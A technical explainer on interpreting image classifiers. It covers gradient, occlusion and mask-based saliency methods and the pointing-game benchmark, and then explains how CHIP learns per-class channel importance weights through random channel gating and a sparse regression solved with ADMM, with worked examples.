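# Explaining image classifiers by perturbing their feature channels: learned per-class channel importance

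## Why look at channels instead of pixels?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "tennis ball", usually with a probability. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Before producing a label, a CNN computes many intermediate images, called feature maps or channels. Each channel records where in the picture a learned pattern occurs.

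Channel-perturbation methods explain a trained CNN by switching channels off, or turning them down, and recording how the score for a class changes. They use these changes to estimate channel importance, a number for how much a channel matters to a class. The most elaborate of these methods is CHIP, published by Cui, Wang and Wang in 2019, which learns a weight for every pair of channel and class. The approach grew out of a larger body of work that explains classifiers by marking regions of the image. The argument for using channels is that marked regions leave out part of the explanation.

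### One image through a network

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined an eight-layer CNN they had trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their test pictures shows a Pomeranian dog with a ball.

The network receives a 224 by 224 pixel crop of the photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 96 filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, each 7 by 7 by 3. Each filter slides across the picture two pixels at a time. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting grid of numbers, called a channel, has high values where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. The 96 filters produce 96 channels. The layer then shrinks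 each channel by keeping the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and evens out the contrast across channels, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55.

Later layers treat these channels the way the first layer treated the colours. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, give the general formula. For a filter that moves one position at a time, the value of output channel *o* at position (*i*, *j*) is

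$$c_{i,j,o} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h,w}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\theta_{h,w,u,o}\; f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big)$$

Here *f* is the stack of *N* incoming channels, θ contains the filter weights, *h* and *w* run over the filter's height and width, and σ is usually the ReLU. Because of the sum over *u*, each new channel depends on all *N* incoming channels, so switching off one channel can change every channel in the next layer.

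After five such layers, the image of the Pomeranian has become 256 channels, each a 6 by 6 grid of numbers. Zeiler and Fergus collected the image patches that activated each channel most strongly to find out what it responded to. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and channels in the third responded to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Some channels in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth responded to whole objects such as keyboards.

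Their network passes all 9,216 remaining numbers to fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. Other designs first average each channel over its positions. This average is the channel's pooled activation, one number per channel and image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks of this type, in which only a weighted sum separates the pooled activations from the class scores:

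$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k, \qquad P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}}$$

*F<sub>k</sub>* is the activation of channel *k* pooled over its *Z* positions, and *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* is the weight of that channel for class *c*. The logit *S<sub>c</sub>* is the raw score for class *c*. The last step, the softmax, turns the logits of all classes into probabilities *P<sub>c</sub>* that add up to one.

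Explanations of the logit and of the probability can differ. If an image has logits of 5 for Pomeranian, 3 for tennis ball and 1 for a third class, the softmax gives Pomeranian a probability of 0.87. If somebody covers the ball and its logit drops to 1, the probability of Pomeranian rises to 0.96, although the evidence for the dog has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit for this reason.

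### What counts as an explanation

Most explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, heatmaps that mark the image regions credited with the decision. A saliency map can look convincing without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network used to make its decision.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju et al. (2016) define faithfulness as how accurately a visualisation explains the function the model has learned. They add that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire model, which nobody could read. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the network's output, such as "rotating the picture does not change the label". The explanation is then as faithful as its predictions are accurate, which has the advantage that anyone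 can test it.

Agreement with human judgement is a poor substitute for such a test. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognised the car from the road, a faithful map should mark the road, yet an evaluator who compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the car will count that as an error. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 methods, similarly notes that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful map can expose a shortcut people would rather the model had not taken.

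An explanation can also concern either one image or a whole class, and Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds. Each of their saliency maps explains a single image. To explain a class, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the class's logit was high, which produced a composite of what the network associated with that class. One kind of explanation does not provide the other because, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a feature that matters to the model in general may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

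### Gradients

The cheapest way to make a saliency map is to ask how the class score would react to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A CNN is far from linear, but close to a given image *I*<sub>0</sub> a straight-line approximation holds:

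$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\Big|_{I_0}$$

Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The backward pass uses backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, to compute the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel's three colour values. Each pixel's value in the map is the largest of the three derivatives in absolute value.

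Fong and Vedaldi found a flaw in using gradients as explanations. If a classifier is linear, its gradient is the weight vector *w* for every picture, so a robin and a fire engine get the same explanation. The gradient describes how the classifier responds to arbitrary small changes, but the user wants to know what the content of this picture contributed. They suspect that this is why plain gradient maps of real networks look diffuse, with strong responses in regions where there is nothing obvious to see.

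Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced, cleans up the picture by changing how the backward signal crosses a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through wherever the ReLU's input was positive on the way forward. Guided backpropagation also requires the backward signal itself to be positive:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}(f^{l} > 0)\cdot\mathbf{1}(R^{l+1} > 0)\cdot R^{l+1}$$

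This blocks everything that would lower the activation under study. The resulting images are sharp enough to show whiskers and fur, but they no longer show a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves note. The images also barely depend on the class being explained. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained nearly the same guided-backpropagation image for both classes. They then made such images from photographs containing two kinds of object and asked 43 online workers which of the two each image depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

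Their own method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, and this is where channels enter the story. It extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues had devised for networks that end in average pooling. In those networks the logit is a weighted sum of pooled channels, so one can swap the order of the sums and add up the channels first, position by position:

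$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

The map *M<sub>c</sub>* adds up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant factor, but CAM only works on networks with the right architecture. To fit it to other networks, Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers, added average pooling and retrained. The share of validation images whose top label was wrong rose from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older network.

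Grad-CAM needs no surgery because it estimates the channel weights from gradients. With *f<sub>k</sub>* again for channel *k* and *S<sub>c</sub>* for the logit of class *c*, the steps are:

1. Run the image forward and store the channels of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run the derivative of *S<sub>c</sub>* back to that layer.
3. Average the derivative over all positions of each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
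4. Add up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the result, often only 14 by 14, to the size of the picture.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\, f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Suppose that for "Pomeranian" a fur channel has the weight 0.5 and a channel for round objects has −0.2. Over the dog's face, the fur channel's activation is 4 and the other's is 0, so the map's value is 2. Over the ball, the activations are 0 and 5, so the weighted sum is −1. The ReLU sets this to 0, and the map highlights only the dog. In a network built for CAM, the gradient of the logit with respect to each position of channel *k* is *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* divided by *Z*, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM weights up to a constant factor.

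Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing heatmaps with the change in score when they covered patches of the picture. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is better but still weak. A more persuasive result came from a classifier they trained to tell doctors from nurses. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men while 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on a more even test set rose from 82% to 90%.

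All gradient methods share one weakness, saturation, which Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, lists among the reasons why researchers looked for alternatives. A function of one variable is enough to show it:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the output is 1, and setting x to 0 lowers it to 0, so x is responsible for the entire output. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, which would suggest that x has no importance, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. If x is the activation of a channel, Grad-CAM gives that channel a weight of zero and drops it from the heatmap. One remedy that Pham describes, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path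 and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. The other remedy is to set x to zero instead of using gradients.

### Covering parts of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus did this with pixels, moving a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". The meaning of such a map is clear, unlike that of a guided backpropagation map, but producing it takes more computation. Petsiuk and colleagues, using a square of 64 pixels moved in steps of eight, had to run the network once for each of about 440 positions. A single square also tests only one region at a time. If a picture contains two dogs and either would be enough for the classification, covering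 one changes the probability little, so both appear unimportant.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, covers several regions at once and lets a regression sort out who did what. It divides the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them and runs the classifier on each altered picture. Then it fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier's outputs:

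$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero weights}$$

The vector *z'* lists which superpixels are present (1) or grey (0), *f*(*z*) is the probability the network assigns to the class for that altered picture, and π<sub>x</sub> gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original. The coefficients *w* are the explanation. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects *K* superpixels with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. CHIP applies much the same method to channels.

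Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has limits. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the picture, no linear surrogate will be faithful. Superpixels also cannot express some kinds of behaviour. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint that covers the whole image, which no list of present and absent patches can describe. A separate segmentation algorithm produces the patches, so the regions that LIME can name are fixed before it queries the classifier. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines this dependence on segmentation for scanned documents.

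RISE does away with both the segmentation and the regression. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shift it by a random amount. They multiply the picture by this mask, run the network, and repeat the procedure 4,000 times for VGG16 and 8,000 times for ResNet50, two widely used CNNs. The importance of pixel λ is the average of the scores, each weighted by how much of that pixel the mask *M<sub>i</sub>* let through:

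$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

*N* is the number of masks and ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the formula, leaving aside the masks' smooth edges, as the mean prediction over all masks that keep the pixel. A pixel with no influence therefore gets the average score across all masks, not zero, so only the differences within a RISE map are informative. RISE uses a coarse grid because switching pixels independently can disrupt the network in ways that have little to do with the picture's content, and because the grid cuts the number of possible masks to 2<sup>49</sup>. A few thousand samples are still a tiny fraction of that, and Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps are noisy.

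Instead of drawing masks at random, one can search for a good one. Fong and Vedaldi look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score. Their mask *m* has a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) for every pixel, Φ(*x*<sub>0</sub>; *m*) is the picture with the removed parts blurred, and they minimise

$$\lambda\,\lVert 1 - m\rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big)$$

The first term penalizes every pixel removed, and the second penalizes whatever is left of the score. An opposite version searches for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high. Both versions follow gradients over about 300 small steps, so the search can move off a flat region where a single gradient would be uninformative. Without further constraints, the search tends to find odd-looking masks that exploit artefacts of the network, so the method also penalizes ragged shapes and jitters the mask at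 random.

One can check a learned mask's explanation by editing the picture. A competing method had highlighted the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box over that bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

λ is awkward because it trades mask area against class score, two quantities with no common unit, and a different λ gives a different mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove the trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For a given fraction *a* of the picture, they find the smooth mask of exactly that size that gives the highest logit, and they repeat this for several sizes between 5% and 80%. The explanation is the smallest mask that reaches the logit of the untouched picture, so no smaller mask would be enough. In 98.45% of the ImageNet validation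 images, showing the network more of the picture never lowered the score on the way up to that size.

### The pointing game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Bargal and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game to compare the many methods of drawing saliency maps. For each object class in a picture, the evaluator takes the highest point of that class's saliency map and counts a hit if it falls on an object of that class, with a tolerance of 15 pixels. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. Fong and colleagues ran the game on the 4,952 test images of VOC07, a standard collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects. The figures in brackets are for a difficult subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another class is also present.

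| Source of the map | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 (42.4) | 69.6 (42.4) |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 (56.9) | 72.3 (56.8) |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 (53.0) | 77.2 (59.4) |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 (74.0) | 90.4 (82.3) |
| RISE | 86.9 (75.1) | 86.4 (78.8) |
| Fixed-area masks | 88.0 (76.1) | 88.9 (78.7) |

The fixed-area masks scored 1.4 points higher than Grad-CAM on VGG16 and 1.5 points lower on ResNet50. These gaps may be too small to mean much, because scores for the same method can differ by more than that. Petsiuk and colleagues reported 88.9 for RISE on ResNet50, and a re-run a year later gave 86.4. The fixed-area results also depend on how the masks are converted for the pointing game. A mask of fixed area has no highest point, so Fong and colleagues had to add up masks of four sizes and blur the sum to get one.

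These results are now dated. The methods that Eshghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026 increasingly deal with several layers at once, with transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and with models that match pictures to free text. But the table still shows clearly that the pointing game has little to do with faithfulness. Pointing at the centre of every picture, without consulting the network, scores almost 70%. Fong and colleagues note that some gradient-based methods produce the same map whatever the network's weights are, a defect that randomisation tests can detect but the pointing game is not designed to find. And when Zhang, Bargal and colleagues found a map for "sink" that pointed at the tap, the game counted it as a miss, although taps and sinks occur together so often that the network may well have relied on the tap.

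### What a pixel map leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful pixel map shows only where the evidence lies. Stripes, fur, colour and the outline of an ear can all occupy the same patch of a photograph, and a heatmap over that patch doesn't show which of them mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues ran into this problem with a photograph of a cat. The Grad-CAM map located the animal easily but didn't show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. They then multiplied the heatmap by a guided-backpropagation image, which brought out the stripes but left open whether the network had used them.

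Eshghi and colleagues observe that most methods in the CAM family build their heatmap as a weighted sum of channels and differ mainly in how they estimate the weights. Those weights are already channel importances for one image, but summing the channels discards them. For example, if a fur channel and an ear channel are active at the same positions with the same strength, weights of 2 and 0 produce the same heatmap as weights of 0 and 2, although the two networks would be relying on different features and would fail on different images of dogs.

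The most active channel is not always the one that matters most to the class score. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the strongest channel of the fifth layer and the class probability as they moved a grey square across each image. In a picture of a Pomeranian, both were sensitive to the dog's face. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on a dog. Three pictures can't show how often this happens, but they do show that one has to change a channel to learn how it affects the score.

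Channels are also better suited to questions about a whole class. The pixel in row 50, column 80 shows a dog's nose in one photograph and sky in the next, so averaging saliency maps over a thousand photographs of Pomeranians produces a blur in the middle. A channel comes from the same filter in every image, so its importance can be averaged, compared between classes, or learned from many images together.

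Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that heatmaps helped people spot biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Fel offers two possible reasons. Heatmaps may show which parts of an image influence a model without showing what the model detects there, or models may work so differently from people that no heatmap would make sense to us. A method based on channels addresses only the first problem.

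Channels are also harder to interpret than pixels. Anyone can look at a highlighted patch and see a wheel, but "channel 212 matters for this class" is meaningless until someone works out what channel 212 responds to. Fong and colleagues therefore consider a list of important channels insufficient on its own. Working out what a channel responds to takes effort and can go wrong. Zeiler and Fergus describe a channel in the fifth layer for which the image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common, with different objects in the foreground of each. They saw that it was responding to the grass in the background only after they projected its activity back onto the pixels.

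## How does CHIP learn a weight for each channel and class?

CHIP (short for "channel-wise disentangled interpretation") turns off many randomly chosen channels of a trained network at once and uses a regression to estimate how much each channel matters to each class. *CHIP* (Cui, Wang and Wang, 2019) adapts the method from LIME, which greys out random patches of a picture and fits a regression for that picture alone. CHIP instead perturbs the channels of a layer and fits the regression to a whole training set. This produces a table of weights with a row for each class and a column for each channel. For the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the network the paper examines most closely, the table has 1,000 rows and 512 columns.

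### Closing channels at random

CHIP leaves the trained network's own weights alone. It adds a gate behind each channel, which multiplies every value in that channel by 1 (open) or 0 (closed). Zero is only one of the values one could put in place of a closed channel. If *A<sub>k</sub>* is the grid of values in channel *k*, with *u* by *v* positions, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is its gate, then

$$\hat{A}_k = d_k A_k, \qquad z_k = \frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\hat{A}_k(i,j)$$

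The number *z<sub>k</sub>* is the channel's pooled activation after gating, which equals its ordinary pooled activation when the gate is open and 0 when the gate is closed.

To build the data for one layer, Cui and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw the number of gates to leave open, with every number equally likely.
2. Choose at random which gates those are and close the rest. The gates in all other layers stay open.
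3. Run an image through the gated network, and record the pooled activations *z* and the scores *g* for all classes.
4. Record the scores *f* of the same image in the untouched network as well.

CHIP generates 100 perturbed networks for every image in the training set. For VGG16, that set is the 1.3 million photographs of the ILSVRC 2015 competition, with 732 to 1,300 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, so there are about a hundred million perturbed networks in total. All of these are the same trained network with different gates closed. For the last convolutional layer, one can save work by computing an image's channels once and then repeating only the few layers behind the gates. For the first layer, almost the whole network has to run again each time.

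The first step draws the number of open gates at random, with every number equally likely. About one run in fifty therefore has ten or fewer gates closed, which gives the regression data on the network close to its normal state. Equally many runs have almost all gates closed. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard LIME software as tossing a fair coin for each patch. With 512 channels, fair coins would leave between about 220 and 290 gates open in nearly every run, so the regression would have no data from near the normal state.

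### The objective

CHIP fits each class separately. For class *c*, it looks for the weight vector *w<sub>c</sub>*, with one entry per channel, that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n} h(d_n)\sum_{s} f^c(X_s)\,\big[w_c\cdot z_{s,n} - g^c(X_s,d_n)\big]^2 + \lambda\lVert w_c\rVert_1, \qquad h(d) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert d-\mathbf{1}\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here *X<sub>s</sub>* is an image and *d<sub>n</sub>* is a vector of gates. The surrogate model predicts a score as a weighted sum of pooled activations, and the bracket holds the difference between this prediction and the perturbed network's score. The scores must be probabilities, not logits, because an equivalent form of the objective takes the square root of *f*, and logits can be negative.

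The factor *f<sup>c</sup>*(*X<sub>s</sub>*) is the probability that the untouched network assigns to the class. A photograph with a Pomeranian probability of 0.9 counts 900 times as much as one with a probability of 0.001, so the fit for "Pomeranian" depends mainly on pictures that the network labels as Pomeranians, rightly or wrongly. This is sensible if the aim is to explain the network and not the breed, but it means that the regression mainly compares Pomeranian pictures with a channel open to Pomeranian pictures with the channel closed, and hardly compares Pomeranians with other things. A fur channel that is active for every dog can therefore get a high weight if closing it lowers the probability. CHIP is also better suited to finding evidence for a class than evidence against it, because a channel that counts against the class, perhaps one for wheels, is seldom active in these pictures.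 Its *z* is then near zero whether its gate is open or not, so the data contain little information about its weight.

The factor *h* gives more influence to runs that resemble the original network. Since each gate is 0 or 1, the squared distance between *d* and the all-open vector is the number of closed gates. If σ² were 100, a run with 10 closed gates would have a weight of 0.90, a run with 100 closed gates 0.37, and a run with half of the 512 gates closed 0.08. Every closed gate counts equally, even if its channel was already zero everywhere in the picture and closing it changes nothing in the network.

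Cui and colleagues give no value for σ, and the choice can change what the weights mean. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analysed a kernel of the same form in LIME, where the default σ for images is 0.25. With that setting, greying out a single patch multiplies a sample's weight by *e*<sup>−16</sup>, about one ten-millionth. The squared-error term almost vanishes, so the penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The explanations also became unstable. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the 20 top-ranked patches from different random seeds had an average overlap of only about 0.4, where 1 means identical sets.

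CHIP pools data from many images, so *z* varies both because gates close and because the images differ, whereas in LIME every difference between samples comes from the perturbation. With a very small σ, the fit would depend on runs with hardly any gates closed, where most of the variation comes from the images. The weights would then reflect which channels are more active when the network is more confident, much more than the effect of closing them. With a very large σ, runs with almost all gates closed would count as much as runs near the original network. The choice of σ also matters for channels that can replace each other, since runs near the original network seldom close both. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) accordingly treats a channel's relevance to the label and its replaceability by neighbours as separate properties.

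The last term is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes small weights to exactly zero, leaving each class with a short list of channels. Cui and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that an explanation has to be simple enough to read and that CNN features are sparse by nature. The evidence for natural sparsity varies by network. *CASE* (2025), which counts active channels in several architectures, reports fewer than 20 per class on average in the last convolutional layer of DenseNet, but broad activation across many channels in VGG, the family that includes VGG16. It is still possible that only a few of those active channels matter, but some of the sparsity in CHIP's weights may come from the penalty rather than the network.

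The penalty also affects classes unequally. The same λ applies to all 1,000 classes, but the squared-error term is a sum that grows with the number of images and with the network's confidence in them. Other things being equal, a class with 732 images has a smaller sum relative to the penalty than a class with 1,300, so its weights will shrink more and it will appear to depend on fewer channels. Cui and colleagues do not give λ either, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

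### Two channels by hand

In a hypothetical example with a single image, a layer has two channels with pooled activations of 4 and 2. The gates can be set in four ways, for which the network gives the following scores. We fit the surrogate to these scores with equal sample weights and no penalty.

| Open channels | *z* | Network's score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (4, 2) | 0.9 | 0.933 |
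| First only | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.767 |
| Second only | (0, 2) | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations:

$$32\,w_1 + 8\,w_2 = 6.8, \qquad 8\,w_1 + 8\,w_2 = 2.2$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves 24*w*<sub>1</sub> = 4.6, so *w*<sub>1</sub> is about 0.192 and *w*<sub>2</sub> about 0.083. The fit isn't perfect, because the two channels' separate scores add up to 1.0, while the score with both open is 0.9. No weighted sum can match all three scores, so the regression spreads the error over the three runs with an open channel, and each prediction is off by 0.033.

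Each unit of pooled activation in the first channel adds 0.192, the channel's weight, to the predicted score. In this picture, the first channel contributes its weight times its activation, 0.192 × 4 = 0.767, and the second contributes 0.083 × 2 = 0.167. People call both the weight and the contribution "importance", so the two are easy to confuse. In another picture of the same class, with pooled activations of 1 and 9, the same weights would give contributions of 0.192 and 0.75, and the channel with the smaller weight would account for most of the score.

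A ranking of channels by weight can change when the network's behaviour does not. If we multiply the second channel's filter, including its bias, by 10 and divide all the weights that the next layer applies to that channel by 10, the network's output stays the same for every image, because a ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged. The pooled activation is now 20 instead of 2, so an unpenalised regression gives a weight of 0.0083 instead of 0.083, while the contribution stays at 0.167. With the penalty, the contributions can change too, because the objective does not first put the channels on a common scale. A channel with low activations needs a larger weight to make the same contribution as a channel with high activations, so it incurs a larger penalty.

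LIME's coefficients are contributions rather than weights. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME returns, given enough samples, when the model it explains is linear. The coefficient of a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement value. A patch of black pixels therefore gets a coefficient of zero if the replacement is also black, however large the model's weights are there. CHIP gets weights because it regresses on *z*, which contains the activations, instead of on the gates. In the two-channel example, regressing on the gates would have given coefficients of 0.767 and 0.167 directly.

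Regressing on *z* makes it possible to fit one equation to many images, because a coefficient on *z* at least lets a channel's contribution grow with its activation. A coefficient on a gate would have to represent the same contribution whether the channel was strongly active or silent in an image.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents a later method called COAR. Like CHIP, COAR switches off random sets of convolutional filters and fits a linear regression, but it uses the gates as inputs and fits a separate regression for each image. The regression predicts the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. For ResNet50, Shah and colleagues considered 22,720 filters across the whole network, switched off 5% of them at a time, and ran about 100,000 such ablations per image. CHIP runs 100 per image, or about 100,000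 for an entire class. On ablations not used for fitting, COAR's predictions correlated with the network's actual outputs better than those of four simpler methods. Cui and colleagues report no such check of their surrogate.

COAR and the standard LIME software also include an intercept, a constant that the regression adds to every prediction. CHIP has none, so it always predicts zero when every channel is closed. In the two-channel example, an intercept would be 0.025 and would lower the contributions to 0.75 and 0.15. Omitting it probably does little harm in CHIP. With all the last-layer channels at zero, VGG16 still produces probabilities from its bias terms, but they average only 0.001 across the 1,000 classes. A regression on logits would need an intercept more, because logits need not be near zero when the channels are.

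### Solving for the weights

With the penalty, one can't simply set the derivatives to zero, because the absolute value has a kink there. But the objective is convex, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. Cui and colleagues solve it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for objectives that consist of two parts, each of which is easy to minimise alone. They make a copy *m* of the weight vector, apply the squared error to *w* and the penalty to *m*, and require the two to be equal. To enforce this, they add two terms that charge for any disagreement:

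$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,n} h f\,(w\cdot z - g)^2 + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 + p^{T}(w-m) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-m\rVert_2^2$$

The subscripts of *h*, *f*, *z* and *g* are as before. The vector *p* holds one multiplier per channel for the difference between *w* and *m*, and ρ is a positive constant. With *q* = −*p*/ρ, the last two terms combine into (ρ/2)‖*w* − *m* − *q*‖² plus a term that depends on neither *w* nor *m*. The algorithm then repeats three updates.

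For the update of *w*, it holds *m* and *q* fixed. Only squares of *w* remain, so the derivative is linear and the minimum has a formula:

$$w \leftarrow \Big(\sum_{s,n} h f\, z z^{T} + \rho I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{s,n} h f\, g\, z + \rho\,(m+q)\Big)$$

This is ridge regression (least squares with a quadratic penalty), except that it pulls the weights towards *m* + *q* instead of zero. Tibshirani notes in the lecture *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* that the added ρ*I* makes the matrix invertible for any data. Without it, CHIP's matrix would not be invertible if a channel were never active in the pictures, because that channel would add only zeros to the sum.

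The update of *m* splits into a separate problem for each channel. With *v* = *w* − *q*, each entry has to minimise λ|*m<sub>k</sub>*| + (ρ/2)(*v<sub>k</sub>* − *m<sub>k</sub>*)². If *m<sub>k</sub>* is positive, the derivative is zero at *m<sub>k</sub>* = *v<sub>k</sub>* − λ/ρ, which only makes sense if *v<sub>k</sub>* is larger than λ/ρ. The negative side works the same way, and in between the best value is zero. The result is the soft threshold:

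$$m_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} v_k - \lambda/\rho & \text{if } v_k > \lambda/\rho\\ 0 & \text{if } |v_k| \le \lambda/\rho\\ v_k + \lambda/\rho & \text{if } v_k < -\lambda/\rho\end{cases}$$

Finally, the multipliers record how far apart the two copies still are: *q* ← *q* − (*w* − *m*).

In the two-channel example, let λ be 0.4 and ρ be 8, so the threshold λ/ρ is 0.05. Both *m* and *q* start at zero. The ridge step gives weights of 0.158 and 0.058. The soft threshold subtracts 0.05 from each, leaving 0.108 and 0.008. It would have set a weight of 0.03 to zero. Both entries of *q* are now −0.05. In the next round, subtracting *q* adds 0.05 to each weight, which cancels the 0.05 that the soft threshold then subtracts. The weights in *m* are 0.176 and 0.029 after the second round and 0.189 and 0.033 after the third, then settle at 0.192 and 0.033.

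In this example, the penalty leaves the first weight unchanged and lowers the second from 0.083 to 0.033. The penalty pushes both weights down, but as the second weight shrinks, more of the joint score is left for the first to fit, and here the two effects on the first weight cancel exactly. Once λ exceeds about 0.67, the second weight is zero, even though opening the second channel alone raises the score from 0 to 0.2. CHIP gives a channel a weight of zero when the channel improves the fit too little to offset its penalty, so the network may still use a channel whose weight is zero.

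According to Tibshirani, ADMM usually gets reasonably close to the solution within a handful of rounds but needs many more for high accuracy. The choice of ρ affects the speed but not the final minimum. The matrix in the ridge step does not change between rounds, so the algorithm needs to factorise it only once per class. For the last layer of VGG16, this means factorising a thousand 512 by 512 matrices, which takes little computation compared with producing the hundred million runs.

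### Why VGG16 needs a regression at all

For some networks, all this work would return numbers that anyone can read directly from the trained network. These are the networks for which Zhou and colleagues devised CAM. With the bias at zero, their logit is a weighted sum of pooled activations, so closing gates just deletes terms from it:

$$S_c(d) = \sum_k w^c_k\, d_k F_k = w^c\cdot z$$

*F<sub>k</sub>* is the pooled activation of channel *k* with its gate open. If CHIP's regression were run on these logits without a penalty, the classifier's own weights would fit every run exactly. The factors *f* and *h* would make no difference, since they only weight the errors and there would be none. The regression would recover the classifier's weights as long as the recorded values of *z* vary enough to tell the channels apart, which fails for a channel that is never active. The match would not hold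 for probabilities, because the softmax is not linear.

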